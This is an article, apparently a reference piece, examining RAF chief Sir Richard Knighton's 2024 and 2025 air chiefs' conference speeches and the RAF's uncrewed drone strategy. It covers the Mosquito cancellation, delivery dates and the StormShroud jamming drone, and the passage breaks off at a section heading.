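# Sir Richard Knighton's 2024 and 2025 conference speeches on autonomy and the future Royal Air Force

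## Knighton, the conference and the RAF's drone plans before July 2024

Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton was Chief of the Air Staff, the professional head of the Royal Air Force (RAF), from June 2023 until September 2025, when he became Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of all the UK armed forces. He told an arms fair, "I'm an aerosystems engineer" (*Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton DSEI Keynote 2023*). Tim Robinson, editor of the Royal Aeronautical Society's magazine, described him as the first head of the RAF from outside aircrew, in the bulletin that opens with the Air & Space Power Association's *Chair's Letter* (2023). Much of his earlier career concerned what the forces should buy. In 2014 he worked on the launch of the programme for Britain's next fighter, as he recalled at the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Future Aviation Capabilities* (2024) hearing. By 2019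 he was Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff for military capability, according to the RAF's *CAS Lord Trenchard Memorial Speech* (2024). In February 2023 he gave evidence as the RAF's Deputy Commander for Capability and People at the Defence Committee's *Work of the Chief of the Air Staff* (2023) session.

As Chief of the Air Staff, Knighton gave a keynote at the Global Air and Space Chiefs' Conference in London each July from 2023 to 2025. In 2024 and 2025 he spoke briefly about uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside the RAF's crewed jets, drawing on plans the RAF had published in March 2024.

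### The conference

The Air & Space Power Association, a membership body that promotes understanding of military air and space power, organises the conference, and the RAF hosts it. *The Chief of the Air Staff's Global Air & Space Chiefs' Conference* (2024), the association's page for that year's event, describes an annual audience of 550 senior military and business people, including more than 50 heads of air and space forces and other commands. The 2024 conference, on deterrence, took place on 17 and 18 July at the Institution of Engineering and Technology. Coaches then took delegates to the Royal International Air Tattoo, the air show at RAF Fairford.

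The air chief speaks several times at the conference. In 2024 Knighton had a slot in the introductions after lunch on the first day, his keynote on the second morning and a share of the closing remarks. His predecessor, Air Chief Marshal Sir Mike Wigston, followed a similar pattern two years earlier. Wigston (2022), in *Chief of the Air Staff speech*, began his morning address by referring to his opening remarks of the previous day. In 2024 Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, spoke immediately before Knighton's keynote, and General David Allvin, then chief of the US Air Force, spoke in the same hour as Knighton. A panel on technology came next, and the programme used the phrase "AI-Assisted, Augmented, Autonomous and Robotic" to describe the future that panel would discuss, not Knighton's speech. Pollard and Knighton talked about the same drones within the same hour, so it is easy to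 credit one with the other's words.

"Air and Space Power" is a separate thing, the title of a magazine, although people confuse the two. The RAF (2024) edition has articles by officers and officials on subjects such as the Rivet Joint surveillance aircraft and defences against drones. The RAF (2025) edition has articles on airdrops over Gaza and counter-drone work at the Paris Olympics. It also has one by the president of the Air & Space Power Association, which probably adds to the confusion.

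### What an autonomous collaborative platform is

The RAF calls the new aircraft autonomous collaborative platforms, or ACPs. Its *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* of March 2024 defines an ACP as an uncrewed vehicle that shows autonomous behaviour and can work with other assets, crewed or uncrewed.

Both parts of the definition distinguish an ACP from the drones the RAF already flew. Reaper and its replacement, Protector, which the RAF (2025) was bringing into service, are remotely piloted aircraft. Each has a pilot on the ground who is trained and certified to the same standard as the pilot of a crewed aircraft. The RAF wanted a supervisor to assign tasks to several ACPs at once, which would carry them out without continuous human control. The strategy's lexicon borrows NATO's distinction between automated and autonomous systems. An automated system follows fixed rules to a predictable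 result, while an autonomous one works towards a goal within set limits, using what it has learned and what it senses, and its course may be unpredictable. The RAF added in a footnote that autonomy was not yet advanced enough for the whole system to operate without people, so the definition partly described an aim.

The RAF also had a military reason for going beyond Reaper and Protector. Its remotely piloted aircraft had flown more than 145,000 operational hours, providing surveillance and carrying out strikes. The strategy's foreword acknowledges that the aircraft are more vulnerable against an opponent with modern air defences.

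### Why the RAF wanted cheap numbers

The RAF's case for ACPs starts from a problem with its combat aircraft, which carry many sensors and weapons on a single expensive airframe. To keep these aircraft useful, the RAF keeps adding equipment that makes them better at destroying targets and avoiding destruction. Each addition raises the cost of the aircraft and the time it takes to buy, and makes commanders less willing to risk it in the airspace the equipment was meant for. The RAF calls this a paradox and lists it among the problems to solve, along with slow procurement, too few places to fly from, and the difficulty of training enough crews for a large war.

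Cheaper uncrewed aircraft are one solution because the force can accept losing some. According to the strategy, each costs an order of magnitude less than a traditional crewed aircraft. If one is lost, there is no pilot to rescue. Designers can also spread jammers, sensors and weapons over several airframes, so that one loss removes only part of what the group can do. The RAF's analysts listed uses such as relaying data into and out of defended areas, finding and attacking targets there, and suppressing air defences with decoys or with jammers that fly close to the enemy's radars. For the more expensive types, their early findings suggested that the benefit might come mainly from having more combat aircraft, and less from anything specific the autonomy could do.

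The RAF admits that high-end uncrewed systems, at the time of writing, cost about as much as more capable crewed aircraft. In 2024, the argument from price therefore held for simple drones, but for complex ones it depended on costs continuing to fall.

*Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2024), by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, cites the RAF's stated focus on overwhelming an adversary's air defences and concludes that ACPs are designed from the outset for attack rather than defence. That is a fair reading of their main purpose but not of the whole plan, since the RAF also wanted ACPs to protect its most valuable aircraft, relay communications and move cargo.

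### Three tiers and a date

The RAF sorted autonomous collaborative platforms (ACPs) into tiers by how serious the loss of one would be. Its diagram of the tiers gives examples, which the RAF labels as illustrations, not funded programmes.

Tier 1 aircraft are disposable, lasting for one mission or very few. Knighton told the House of Commons Defence Committee in February 2024 that they would cost hundreds of thousands of pounds each. The diagram includes Banshee, a long-established target drone, and a drone called Auklet, and Drone Wars UK takes both to be Tier 1. The group adds that, according to some reports, Ukrainian forces turned Banshee into a one-way attack weapon.

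Tier 2 aircraft are attritable, meaning that the RAF expects them to survive a mission but can accept losses. Knighton put this more loosely to the MPs, saying that the RAF would expect these aircraft to come back "sometimes". The example is Gremlin, an American design at the upper end of the tier.

Tier 3 drones are survivable. Losing one would significantly affect how the RAF fights, so the RAF must plan to get it back. For this tier, the diagram shows only a generic "uncrewed core platform". Knighton told the committee that Taranis, a British stealth drone project from about 15 years earlier, was a rough parallel.

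The RAF envisaged that by 2030 ACPs would be an integral part of the force and routinely operate with crewed aircraft, and that Tier 2 would be a critical component of the combat fleet. By 2035, ACPs were to work seamlessly with the new fighter that Britain is developing with Italy and Japan. These plans depended on funding, industrial support and further analysis, and the strategy had no budget, with the level of resource "yet to be defined". Knighton told the committee that the United States was setting aside $5.8 billion over the next few years for its equivalent, called collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), and Drone Wars UK reported a US planning assumption of an initial 1,000 aircraft.

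The RAF also wanted to buy and fly these aircraft under different rules. For the most dangerous operations, the strategy allows some of the regulation that normally governs military purchases to be relaxed or dropped. Knighton was blunter at the launch, saying the forces would have to "do less testing and live with lower standards of performance and quality", according to Drone Wars UK. His reason was speed, since new equipment would otherwise arrive too late to matter in a future fight.

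### Mosquito

The RAF had already tried to start nearer the top of this range. Project Mosquito was to produce a demonstrator for a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed fighter, in this case the F-35B. Breaking Defense reported that the demonstrator was due to fly by the end of 2023 and that the American firms Northrop Grumman and Spirit AeroSystems were working on it with the British company Callen-Lenz. Osborne reported in *UK Royal Air Force Halts Mosquito Loyal Wingman Work* that the project was worth £30 million. On 24 June 2022 the RAF's Rapid Capabilities Office, which exists to bring in new equipment quickly, stopped the project at the design stage.

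The official reason for ending Mosquito was cost-effectiveness. Airforce Technology reported that a parallel analysis by the RAF and the government's defence laboratory had concluded that smaller, cheaper aircraft would probably be better value. Officials were reluctant to call Mosquito a failure. Jeremy Quin, then the procurement minister, said it "was not a procurement programme", and Wigston said, according to Janes, that the RAF had gained a huge amount from it in digital design and new manufacturing techniques. Knighton told the MPs in February 2024 that it was a really good example of investment in innovation and learning, and that the RAF had stopped it after learning as much as it needed to.

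Some of that is what is usually said when a project is cancelled. Mosquito never flew, so it failed as a demonstrator and taught the RAF nothing about operating such an aircraft. But the ministry does seem to have learned the lesson about price. A follow-on project for low-cost uncrewed aircraft came within months, and Jennings (2022) reported that the ministry said it was applying lessons from Mosquito and from trials with drone swarms. By 2024 the RAF had reversed the order of work. Knighton told the committee that the RAF's cost-benefit analysis showed it should focus first on Tier 1. He expected to begin with small drones carrying electronic warfare equipment, which would suppress air defences so that Typhoon fighters could get closer to a target. According to Shephard Media's *StormFighter* (2026), the successor to Mosquito went into Tier 2 and so had until 2030.

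On 27 March 2024, Knighton gave the closing keynote at a combat air conference at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. He said the cancellation had given the RAF valuable insights for rethinking what uncrewed aircraft were for, Neumann (2024) reported in *UK disposable frontline drones set for 2025 deployment*. He was cautious about the middle tier. According to GovConExec's *Royal Air Force Unveils Autonomous Collaborative Platforms Strategy*, he argued that the RAF should first work through questions of production, supply chains and operation, and that it needed companies based in Britain to integrate the systems.

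### When the first one was due

The RAF announced its strategy on the day of the RUSI speech, judging by the date in ARPAS-UK's *Royal Air Force Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* (2024). Several dates for the first operational system were circulating that spring.

| Date given | Who gave it | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| "Within a year", so by February 2025 | Knighton, to MPs on 21 February 2024 | Transcript, House of Commons Defence Committee |
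| "Within the next year", so by March 2025 | Knighton, in the announcement of 27 March 2024 | Written statement, RAF |
| End of 2024 | The RAF, in the strategy | Numbered objective, RAF |
| Early 2025 | Aviation Week, a trade magazine | Second-hand, through GovConExec |
| End of 2025 | Knighton, at RUSI on 27 March 2024 | Reporter's paraphrase, Neumann |

The first two broadly agree, and they are the best evidence of what Knighton himself was promising. The strategy's date, the end of 2024, is tighter than either. Drone Wars UK wrote that it echoed what he had told the Defence Committee, but the transcript doesn't support this, because a year from that hearing ran to February 2025. "Early 2025" fits his own range and may only be a journalist's paraphrase of it.

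The last row stands out because, if Neumann's report is right, Knighton gave his RUSI audience a deadline about nine months later than the one in the statement issued under his name the same day. He may have wanted more leeway in front of specialists. It seems likelier that "within the next year" became "by the end of next year" in the reporting, since Neumann paraphrases the date instead of quoting it. Either way, the written statement should count for more.

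It is also not quite clear what was to be first. The strategy mentions "niche solutions" in Tier 1 that could already have an effect in operational theatres, and Aviation Week's *UK RAF Seeking More Advanced Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* also describes disposable systems as already developed. The deadline, however, was for the RAF itself to be equipped with such aircraft and operate them. StormShroud, its first ACP, arrived in April 2025, months after the strategy's date and only weeks after the one in Knighton's statement.

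### The 2023 keynote

Knighton traced the argument behind the hurry to his first appearance at the chiefs' conference, in July 2023, about a month into the job. In *Chief of the Air Staff speech*, Knighton (2025) recalled its main conclusion, that after three decades of shrinking defence budgets and counter-terrorism campaigns, the RAF and other air forces "needed to change" if they were to avoid a war like the one in Ukraine. He said the response was a rewritten doctrine, the RAF's *Air Operating Concept* (2023), published that December with his foreword. The doctrine centres on decision superiority, the ability to make better and faster decisions than an opponent, supported by agility, integration and resilience.

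Deterrence, rather than change, is the main theme of Robinson's 2023 report in the Air & Space Power Association's bulletin. Robinson describes Knighton telling jokes, showing what may have been the first cat meme in an RAF chief's speech, and warning adversaries that the RAF was "ready to fly and fight and that they will lose". Knighton may well have called for change in the speech too, but the summary of it as a call for change is his own, made after two years of arguing for change.

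## The July 2024 speech: deterrence, and a promise of the first drone

Knighton gave his second keynote to the air chiefs on the morning of 18 July 2024. Nobody seems to have published a transcript, though the government published one of his 2025 speech. The Air & Space Power Association (2024) offered recordings of the sessions for replay, but the written evidence consists of summaries by the RAF and the association, a few press reports, and Knighton's own recollection at the conference a year later. Only his recollection mentions drones, and it should be treated with some care because the RAF had by then delivered what he remembered promising.

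### From the cost of war to control of the air

Knighton began with the lives, equipment and money Ukraine has lost in the war, according to the Royal Air Force's *The Chief of the Air Staff's Global Air and Space Chiefs' Conference* (2024). He reminded delegates that Britain took 60 years to repay what it borrowed from the United States and Canada for the Second World War. He concluded, "We're building our Armed Forces to stop an all-out war starting".

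He gave more figures on 11 November 2024 in the annual Trenchard lecture at RUSI, which is the best guide to what he had meant in July. In the RAF's published text, he put British casualties in the Second World War at over 450,000. He said that defence spending had risen from 2.9% in 1936 to 9% in 1939 and more than 50% in 1945, presumably as shares of national income. He was asking for a force strong and resilient enough to stop an all-out war from starting, not one that could win it.

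Those figures show that preventing such a war is worth a great deal, but not how much force would prevent it, which depends on what an opponent believes. General Chance Saltzman, head of the US Space Force, had told the conference the day before that deterrence "lies in the mind of the adversary", according to Armada International's *Protecting World Order Needs Effective Deterrence* (2024). Knighton took the same view in his foreword to the Royal Air Force's *Air & Space Power 2024* (2024), writing that Britain had to understand what its adversaries value and what would change their minds. He offered no way of measuring this in the foreword or the lecture.

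In the keynote, Knighton called NATO the greatest military alliance in history, according to Forces News' *Hard power matters to prevent all-out war* (2024). He said that its capability compared well with Russia's even without the United States, provided its members could "join it up and make it work together".

Knighton then argued that control of the air was central to deterring a large war in Europe. In November he explained that the RAF had largely flown without serious opposition for his whole career, at least above about 10,000 feet, and that he expected it to have to fight for that freedom in future. He used Ukraine as his example of what war becomes when neither side wins control of the air.

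### Four priorities

Knighton recalled in 2025 that he had then set out four priorities for the RAF to develop. Command and control came first, followed by ways to counter anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), the layered missiles, radars and jammers that keep an opponent's forces out of a region. The other two were integrated air and missile defence, and agile combat employment, which means spreading aircraft across many sites, some remote and basic, so that an enemy can't destroy them on a few large bases. Together, the priorities cover both getting through an enemy's defences and protecting the RAF's own aircraft on the ground.

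Jim Beldon, the association's secretary, described the speech in similar terms in its autumn bulletin. He reported that Knighton spoke urgently and warned that Western air forces could no longer count on safe supply lines or "just in time" deliveries. In Beldon's account, dispersal and agility, with robust command and control, would help to provide the necessary "mass, survivability and lethality". Knighton had used the same three words in the RAF's March announcement of its drone strategy, to describe what drones would add to its combat aircraft. He may have applied them to dispersed basing in the July speech, or Beldon may have left out the drones when he condensed two days of speeches into two pages.

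By November the list had changed. Knighton told his RUSI audience that he had given the government's defence reviewers three operational priorities: control of the air, command and control, and missile defence. The list no longer included dispersed basing or a separate heading for countering A2/AD. He discussed drones under control of the air, straight after crewed fighters.

Knighton was discouraging about missile defence. Iran had attacked Israel from the air in April 2024, and the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, had called for a European version of Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down incoming rockets, as Forces News' *Israel's Iron Dome air defence system is not realistic for Europe* recounts. Knighton told the conference that nobody could protect everything all of the time, and added: "We cannot afford an Iron Dome for Europe." In November he gave geography as the reason.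 Israel is about the size of Wales, while Britain and its allies have far more territory, with critical sites scattered across it. He also argued that defence had to include attack. Ukraine couldn't put up a shield against 30,000 glide bombs, he said, so it needed to hit the aircraft that launched them.

Knighton may have softened this position later. In *Britain developing Iron Dome as 'the Russian threat evolves'*, Padgett reported for the broadcaster LBC that Knighton, by then Chief of the Defence Staff, had revealed talks about an Iron Dome system for the UK. But "Iron Dome" may be LBC's shorthand, and a system for Britain differs from the continental one he had ruled out.

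### The high-low mix and Jim Beck's promise

Knighton said in 2025 that his 2024 speech had also covered autonomous collaborative platforms (ACPs) and the importance of the high-low mix. A high-low mix combines a few expensive, advanced systems with many cheaper ones. For the RAF, the expensive systems are mainly its crewed fighters and the cheaper ones are ACPs. In November he called this mix the most cost-effective way to get "combat mass", roughly the number of aircraft and weapons a force can bring to a fight.

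The cheap aircraft can protect a crewed jet by acting as jammers or decoys, even if they don't match a fighter themselves. The jet then destroys more targets and is more likely to return, which is what Knighton meant when he said that ACPs would improve its lethality and survivability.

The high, expensive end could include uncrewed aircraft as well as crewed ones. FlightGlobal reported the idea of a formation of four Tempests, the British name for the next fighter, in which only one would have a crew.

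Knighton recalled that he had persuaded Air Vice-Marshal Jim Beck "to promise in front of all of you" that Beck would deliver the first of a family of ACPs "this year". Beck, who had commanded the first British squadron to fly the F-35B, had become the RAF's director of capability and programmes in April 2024. He may have made the promise during the keynote or on the first day, when, according to the Air & Space Power Association's programme, he appeared on a panel about industry with five company executives.

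"This year" could mean by December 2024 or by the next conference. Knighton was more exact in November, when he said the RAF would have a usable ACP before the end of the financial year on 31 March 2025. StormShroud, which jams radar, arrived the following month.

Knighton had already given MPs much the same timetable in February. In July he made a named officer responsible for meeting it, in front of allied air chiefs and suppliers. The evidence for this is weaker because Knighton told the story while thanking Beck for succeeding, and people more readily recall promises they have kept. His November lecture offers some support. He said there, months before StormShroud arrived, that he had already made the commitment in public, although he may have been referring to his statements in February and March.

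### Why the F-35 and GCAP would need help

The most contested part of the RAF's future in July 2024 was the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), a joint British, Italian and Japanese project to bring a new crewed fighter into service in 2035. Breaking Defense's *UK 'needs' GCAP future fighter* reports that the aircraft would replace British and Italian Typhoons and Japanese F-2s, and that the previous government had committed £2 billion up to May 2025. Labour had just won the general election and ordered a defence review. Asked about GCAP at the conference, Luke Pollard, the new armed forces minister, called it "really important" but declined to prejudge the review.

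Knighton argued for GCAP, and for drones to fly beside it, in the November lecture. He began by noting that the Typhoon was a 1980s design and the F-35 a 1990s one, and that both needed constant improvement. Once two more types had entered service by the end of 2025, the RAF would have more or less the force it would have to fight with until GCAP arrived. China and Russia had their own stealth fighters, the J-20 and the Su-57, and air-to-air missiles such as China's PL-15 were gaining range. Britain therefore needed GCAP to complement the F-35, not replace it. Even together, he said, the two fighters would need ACPs to defeat the threats the RAF saw emerging.

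He asserted that last step more than he argued for it. His reason was probably that the RAF had too few fighters to absorb many losses. It had seven squadrons of Typhoons and two of F-35s, with a third F-35 squadron on the way. If that was his reasoning, drones would matter most in the decade before GCAP, when no other new type of crewed fighter was due, and less as companions to GCAP itself.

Knighton also made a commercial argument. The United States, Australia, Japan, France and Germany were all investing in similar aircraft, so "now is the last safe moment to commit to ACP" if Britain wanted to keep its lead and win the market. It's hard to see what lead he meant, since the RAF had no ACP in service and, as Breaking Defense pointed out, no settled budget for them. A lawmaker had revealed in March that 216 Squadron, which the RAF formed in 2020 to experiment with drones, had not yet carried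 out any drone tests. Another 20 months passed before the RAF launched StormFighter, its programme for an uncrewed combat aircraft (Jennings, 2026, *RAF launches StormFighter CCA effort to become 'Europe's first sixth-generation air force'*).

Others around the conference had different priorities. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, opened the first day by urging air forces to concentrate on ammunition, spare parts, readiness and training for their main missions. Beldon reported Bronk's view that NATO must be ready to fight Russia by 2028, two years before the RAF expected its mid-range drones to matter. In the same bulletin, Andrew Brookes, a former RAF pilot, wrote that Britain could no longer rely on "trendy panaceas such as drones and robots", and proposed buying F-35As that could carry American nuclear bombs.

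Knighton was closer to Bronk than his enthusiasm for drones might suggest. In November he listed people, buildings, spares and weapon stocks among his near-term priorities, and ACPs only among the longer-term ones. He thought fairly modest spending on spares, ground equipment and crews would release unused capacity in the existing fleet.

### Speed, industry and AI

In the July speech, Knighton also told the companies in the room that defence could not treat all of industry in the same way, and that he wanted a new industrial strategy built around "speed, creativity and productivity". The Royal Air Force summary gives no detail, but the November lecture makes clear what he meant by speed. On a recent visit to Ukraine, he had heard that one side could counter the other's new capability within as little as three weeks. Ukrainian developers therefore worked on the answer to the countermeasure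 while they were still building the original system.

He argued that Britain's rules for testing and approving equipment could not keep up with that. The RAF had compared past rates of technological change, especially in wartime, with its own, and had looked at the safety margins that engineers accepted in each period. He concluded that the service would have to test less and accept "lower standards of assured performance and quality". He had said almost the same in March, without the word "assured". The added word matters because equipment with less assurance may still work well, even though the RAF knows less about it when it enters service. Knighton did not say how much less testing he would accept, or for which aircraft, though the argument is much easier to make for a disposable drone than for anything that carries a crew.

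In the accounts of the keynote, Knighton does not mention artificial intelligence. In his foreword to the RAF's 2024 magazine, however, he wrote that future success would depend partly on how quickly the RAF could exploit new digital technology and "how effectively we use autonomy and artificial intelligence". He mentioned hypersonic weapons in the same paragraph, and in the next he wrote that conflict "remains very much a human endeavour" and that success rests on the quality of the RAF's people. His remarks on autonomy and AI were a general statement of intent and named no system or date. Others made the magazine's more specific remarks about drones, including Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, then Chief of the Defence Staff, who wrote in his foreword that uncrewed systems would strengthen "especially our combat air mass".

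Knighton's specific comments about AI came in November and concerned planning. He considered air forces' traditional 72-hour cycle for planning missions too slow, and expected AI tools from the RAF's Rapid Capabilities Office to speed up both the planning and the running of operations. He did not connect AI with the ACPs he had described a few minutes earlier.

### How the press reported it

Most coverage in July led with deterrence. Forces News opened with Knighton's case for armed forces that could prevent all-out war and mentioned Iron Dome further down. *Global Air and Space Chief conference talks deterrence* (Allison, 2024), in the UK Defence Journal, followed the RAF's summary almost point by point and used the same quotations, so it adds little independent evidence. Armada International covered only the first day and led with Bronk. Tim Robinson's article on the conference, "Can air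 power deter the next war?", appeared in the October 2024 issue of the Royal Aeronautical Society's magazine.

Aviation Week reported the remark about Iron Dome. Wall's *Europe Wrestles With Region-Wide Missile Defense Needs* discussed whether Europe could afford large-scale missile defence, and the caption under the main photograph gave the RAF chief's view that it could not.

Forces News, Allison, Armada International, the RAF and Beldon all left out the promise of a first drone. It was a poor news story that week because Knighton had been giving similar dates since February, and reporters could cover a new minister's doubts about a multibillion-pound fighter instead.

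The promise got more attention in November. The Independent's *UK will not have air supremacy over enemies in future wars* led on Knighton's warning that the RAF would have to fight for control of the air. Breaking Defense led on GCAP but also reported that he had reconfirmed the date for the first ACP. It added that the RAF had not said which aircraft it had chosen, only that it would be disposable.

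## The July 2025 speech: the first drone delivered, and the case for speed

Knighton gave his last keynote as Chief of the Air Staff on 17 July 2025, and the government published a full transcript. Less than a tenth of the speech is about drones, or autonomous collaborative platforms (ACPs), and much of that part consists of thanks.

Knighton recalled the promise he had got from Jim Beck a year earlier and praised Beck's team for delivering StormShroud in April. He said they had done it with "a different attitude towards risk" in how the RAF bought and operates the aircraft. Front-line personnel, established defence companies and newcomers had worked on it together. He added that the Strategic Defence Review, the government's defence plan of June 2025, confirmed a direction that air forces had been following for several years. He said air forces had to "do this quickly", but said nothing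 more about how fast the RAF should adopt drones.

In his foreword to the RAF magazine for the conference, he gave more of the reason for hurrying. After the E-7 Wedgetail radar aircraft and the Protector drone, he wrote, there were "no major equipment programmes planned for the next 15 years", so the RAF had to adapt what it had "to maximise our lethality". That can't be literally true, because fifteen years runs to 2040, five years past the date for the new fighter, and in June the government had announced the purchase of a dozen F-35As. In a lecture reported in King's College London's *RAF needs to adapt as world becomes more unstable* (2023), he had said more carefully that he expected the RAF to fight with its existing aircraft for 10 to 15 years. Either way, adding drones like StormShroud would be one of the few ways to improve the force in the meantime, although he didn't mention such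 drones in the foreword.

### How StormShroud works

StormShroud is a small drone, the AR3, fitted with a radar jammer. Tekever, a Portuguese company, builds the AR3 in west Wales and Southampton, and Leonardo makes the jammer, BriteStorm, in Luton. The aircraft has a wingspan of 3.5 metres, cruises at 46 knots and can fly up to 12,000 feet, according to the RAF's *StormShroud Takes Flight*. Its crew launch it from a catapult, and it lands by parachute onto an airbag. The jammer weighs 2.5 kilograms, according to The Aviationist's *UK Reveals StormShroud Electronic Warfare Drone* (2025).

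A radar finds an aircraft by sending out radio pulses and picking up the echo. Leonardo's *A BriteStorm is coming* (2024) describes two ways BriteStorm can interfere with this. It can transmit noise that drowns out the echo, or it can store the radar's pulse digitally and send back altered copies, so that false aircraft appear on the operator's screen. In both cases the air defence crew have trouble tracking the Typhoon or F-35B coming in behind the drone. If they can't track the jet, they can't reliably guide a missile to it.

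Such a small jammer can work because it gets close to the radar. Traditional jamming aircraft stay at long range, so they need large, powerful transmitters. StormShroud is a "stand-in" jammer, which operates inside the range of the enemy's missiles, as Janes explains. A jammer's signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a jammer 10 kilometres from the radar needs only a hundredth of the power it would need at 100 kilometres, other things being equal.

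The defenders may well shoot the drone down at that distance, so it has to be cheap. Molinelli (2025), in *Expendable EW drones delivered to the Royal Air Force*, describes it as a Tier 1 aircraft, the RAF's disposable class. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that officials did not disclose the size of the order, but Tim Robinson wrote in a post from the RAF's press conference, reproduced by The Aviationist, that 216 Squadron would start with 24 aircraft. Molinelli puts the initial investment at £19 million. If that bought only those 24 aircraft, each cost about £800,000, which is consistent with the hundreds of thousands of pounds Knighton had told MPs to expect.

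StormShroud is much slower than a fighter, so the phrase "alongside crewed aircraft" in the government's announcement, *Prime Minister hails game changing UK-made RAF drones*, is only loosely true. At 46 knots the drone needs about 70 minutes to cover 100 kilometres, roughly the range Quwa gives for it, while a Typhoon needs a few minutes. Its crew therefore have to launch it well before the jets arrive, and from fairly near the front. Molinelli reaches the same conclusion from the involvement of the RAF Regiment, the RAF's ground combat force, and adds that the AR3 can fly for ten hours or more but its radio link limits how far it can go. The later StormFighter programme was for a drone that could keep up with a fighter.

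The RAF's Rapid Capabilities Office developed StormShroud with the defence ministry's procurement arm, its laboratory (Dstl) and industry. Dstl analysed what the RAF needed, helped to design the trials and placed technical leaders inside the office, according to *Dstl's pivotal role in StormShroud uncrewed aircraft capability*. The work took a year from approval of an urgent requirement to delivery, according to the RAF's *StormShroud arrival marks the future of UK Air Combat Power*. Quwa says it took less than six months, possibly counting from a later start.

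A year is very fast for military equipment, but both main parts already existed. Leonardo had begun work on BriteStorm in 2017, and the AR3 had flown more than 10,000 hours for Ukraine. The year was spent combining and testing them, so it's a poor guide to how quickly the RAF could develop a new aircraft from scratch.

### April or May

Knighton said StormShroud was delivered in April, while most reports give 2 May, the day it officially entered service and the prime minister visited Leonardo's factory. According to Robinson's post, the RAF said at that day's press conference that StormShroud had been "fielded a month ago as a minimal capability", which puts delivery around the start of April.

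Neither date shows that the squadron was ready to use StormShroud in a war. Molinelli wrote that 216 Squadron declared initial operational capability on 2 May, meaning that it could use the drone on operations in a limited way. But Airforce Technology's *DSEI 2025 Leonardo confirm latest in EW BriteCloud BriteStorm* (2025) reports that Michael Lea, a Leonardo vice president, said in September that this milestone was still up to 12 months away. The RAF's account of the testing fits Lea's statement better. The squadron made its first in-service flight in June 2025 and did not demonstrate several of the drones flying together until that December. In 2026 it was still refining how to use the aircraft and its jammer on operations.

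When Knighton thanked Beck in July, the squadron had been flying StormShroud for about a month. Beck had kept the promise to deliver the aircraft, but the aircraft did not yet have much autonomy, since the RAF reported in 2026 that work had "begun" on advanced autonomy.

### Accepting less proof

Knighton didn't explain the different attitude towards risk in his July speech. He had explained it in the King's lecture, which the college described as recent in a report on 23 November 2023 that didn't give the lecture's exact date.

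Knighton distinguished between operating risk, roughly the danger of using the equipment, and operational risk, the danger to the mission. In peacetime a commander can ground an aircraft because of a doubtful part, but once a war starts, grounding it may be more dangerous than flying it. He therefore wanted equipment "ready, on the shelf" that the RAF had not "proven to a factor of 10 to the minus 8 or 6" but knew enough about to expect it to work. He said this would save time and money and might give the RAF an advantage.

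King's College London gives no unit for those figures. Engineers commonly use such numbers for failures per flying hour, and the following worked example, which is the author's own and not Knighton's, reads them that way. Suppose a drone fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance of seeing no failures in T hours is then e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers need enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5% for a drone that fails exactly once in a million hours:

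T = ln(20) ÷ 0.000001 ≈ 3 million hours

Demonstrating a rate of 10 to the minus 8 would take 300 million hours without a failure. By early 2024 the RAF's entire remotely piloted force had flown about 145,000 operational hours, a twentieth of the three million needed for the easier target. The 24 StormShrouds would have to fly day and night for 14 years without a failure to reach three million. Even if the AR3 had flown its 10,000 hours in Ukraine without a failure, that would only show that it fails less than about once in 3,300 hours.

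Certifying any aircraft takes more than flight hours. Engineers also test its parts separately, analyse how they could fail and add backups. If two independent control computers each fail once in a thousand hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a million hours. But this is true only if the failures are independent, and they wouldn't be if both computers had the same software error. Checking for shared errors takes skilled people and a lot of time, so if the RAF accepts less proof, it can do less analysis as well as less flying.

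A lightly tested drone can enter service sooner and may be as reliable as a thoroughly tested one, but the RAF can't know how reliable it is until it has used the drone a great deal. If an aircraft of this size proves unreliable over a military range, the result is usually just a crashed drone. In combat, a pilot could die, because a Typhoon crew might fly closer to a missile battery in the belief that StormShroud was jamming its radar. A fault common to all 24 drones would be worse than occasional random failures, since all the drones could stop working on the same day. Knighton's case for speed is therefore stronger for the airframe than for the jammer.

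Each side in Ukraine adapts within weeks, as Knighton had heard there, so delay can make even the jammer less useful. Exhaustive proof that it works against last year's radar is of little use if the enemy has since changed that radar. The RAF called StormShroud one of its first "high-risk capabilities", with a "balanced and risk-aware approach to assurance", but did not say in its announcement which checks it had shortened, so it is hard to judge how far it went.

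### *Red Storm Rising*

Most of the keynote was about the need for air forces to fight together with armies, navies, and space and cyber forces. Knighton built it around *Red Storm Rising*, Tom Clancy's Cold War novel about a Soviet attack on NATO, which he said every self-respecting junior officer of his generation had read. In the novel, NATO aircraft have to get through the densest belt of surface-to-air missiles in the world. NATO loses more than a dozen of the West's most advanced aircraft on the first mission.

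NATO could have absorbed such losses in the 1980s, Knighton argued, because it had so many aircraft. It has fewer now, and today's anti-access/area denial (A2/AD) systems have greater range and depth. Russia also has three years of experience in Ukraine. Air forces therefore can't break through alone. Other forces could do little to help in the 1980s, but satellites can now find targets and disrupt enemy communications, hackers can attack command systems, and ships can fire missiles. Ground forces can send in special forces or launch the StormShroud drone. Knighton listed StormShroud among the land forces' contributions, which suits an aircraft launched by catapult near the front.

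Control of the air might then be "limited in time and geography". In his article for the RAF's magazine, Beck similarly expected air forces to fight for a "window of dominance", a short period of control over one area, instead of holding the whole sky. He also expected ACPs to supply much of the necessary mass, because economics would force air forces to use more of them. Knighton didn't connect ACPs to this problem in his speech, and his answer to the same shortage of aircraft was cooperation between the services.

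He used Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a warning. He said Russia's land, air, sea, space and cyber forces had acted separately, though they had seemed to be attacking together, and had often hit or jammed their own side. He also didn't want the West to copy the war that followed, which he called "a 19th Century war, fought with 20th Century tactics and 21st Century weapons". He praised Ukraine's attack on Russia's "strategic assets", presumably the drone raid on Russian bomber bases that June, as an example of innovation and integration, but didn't mention the drones.

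### NEXUS, Gladiator and the NATO problem

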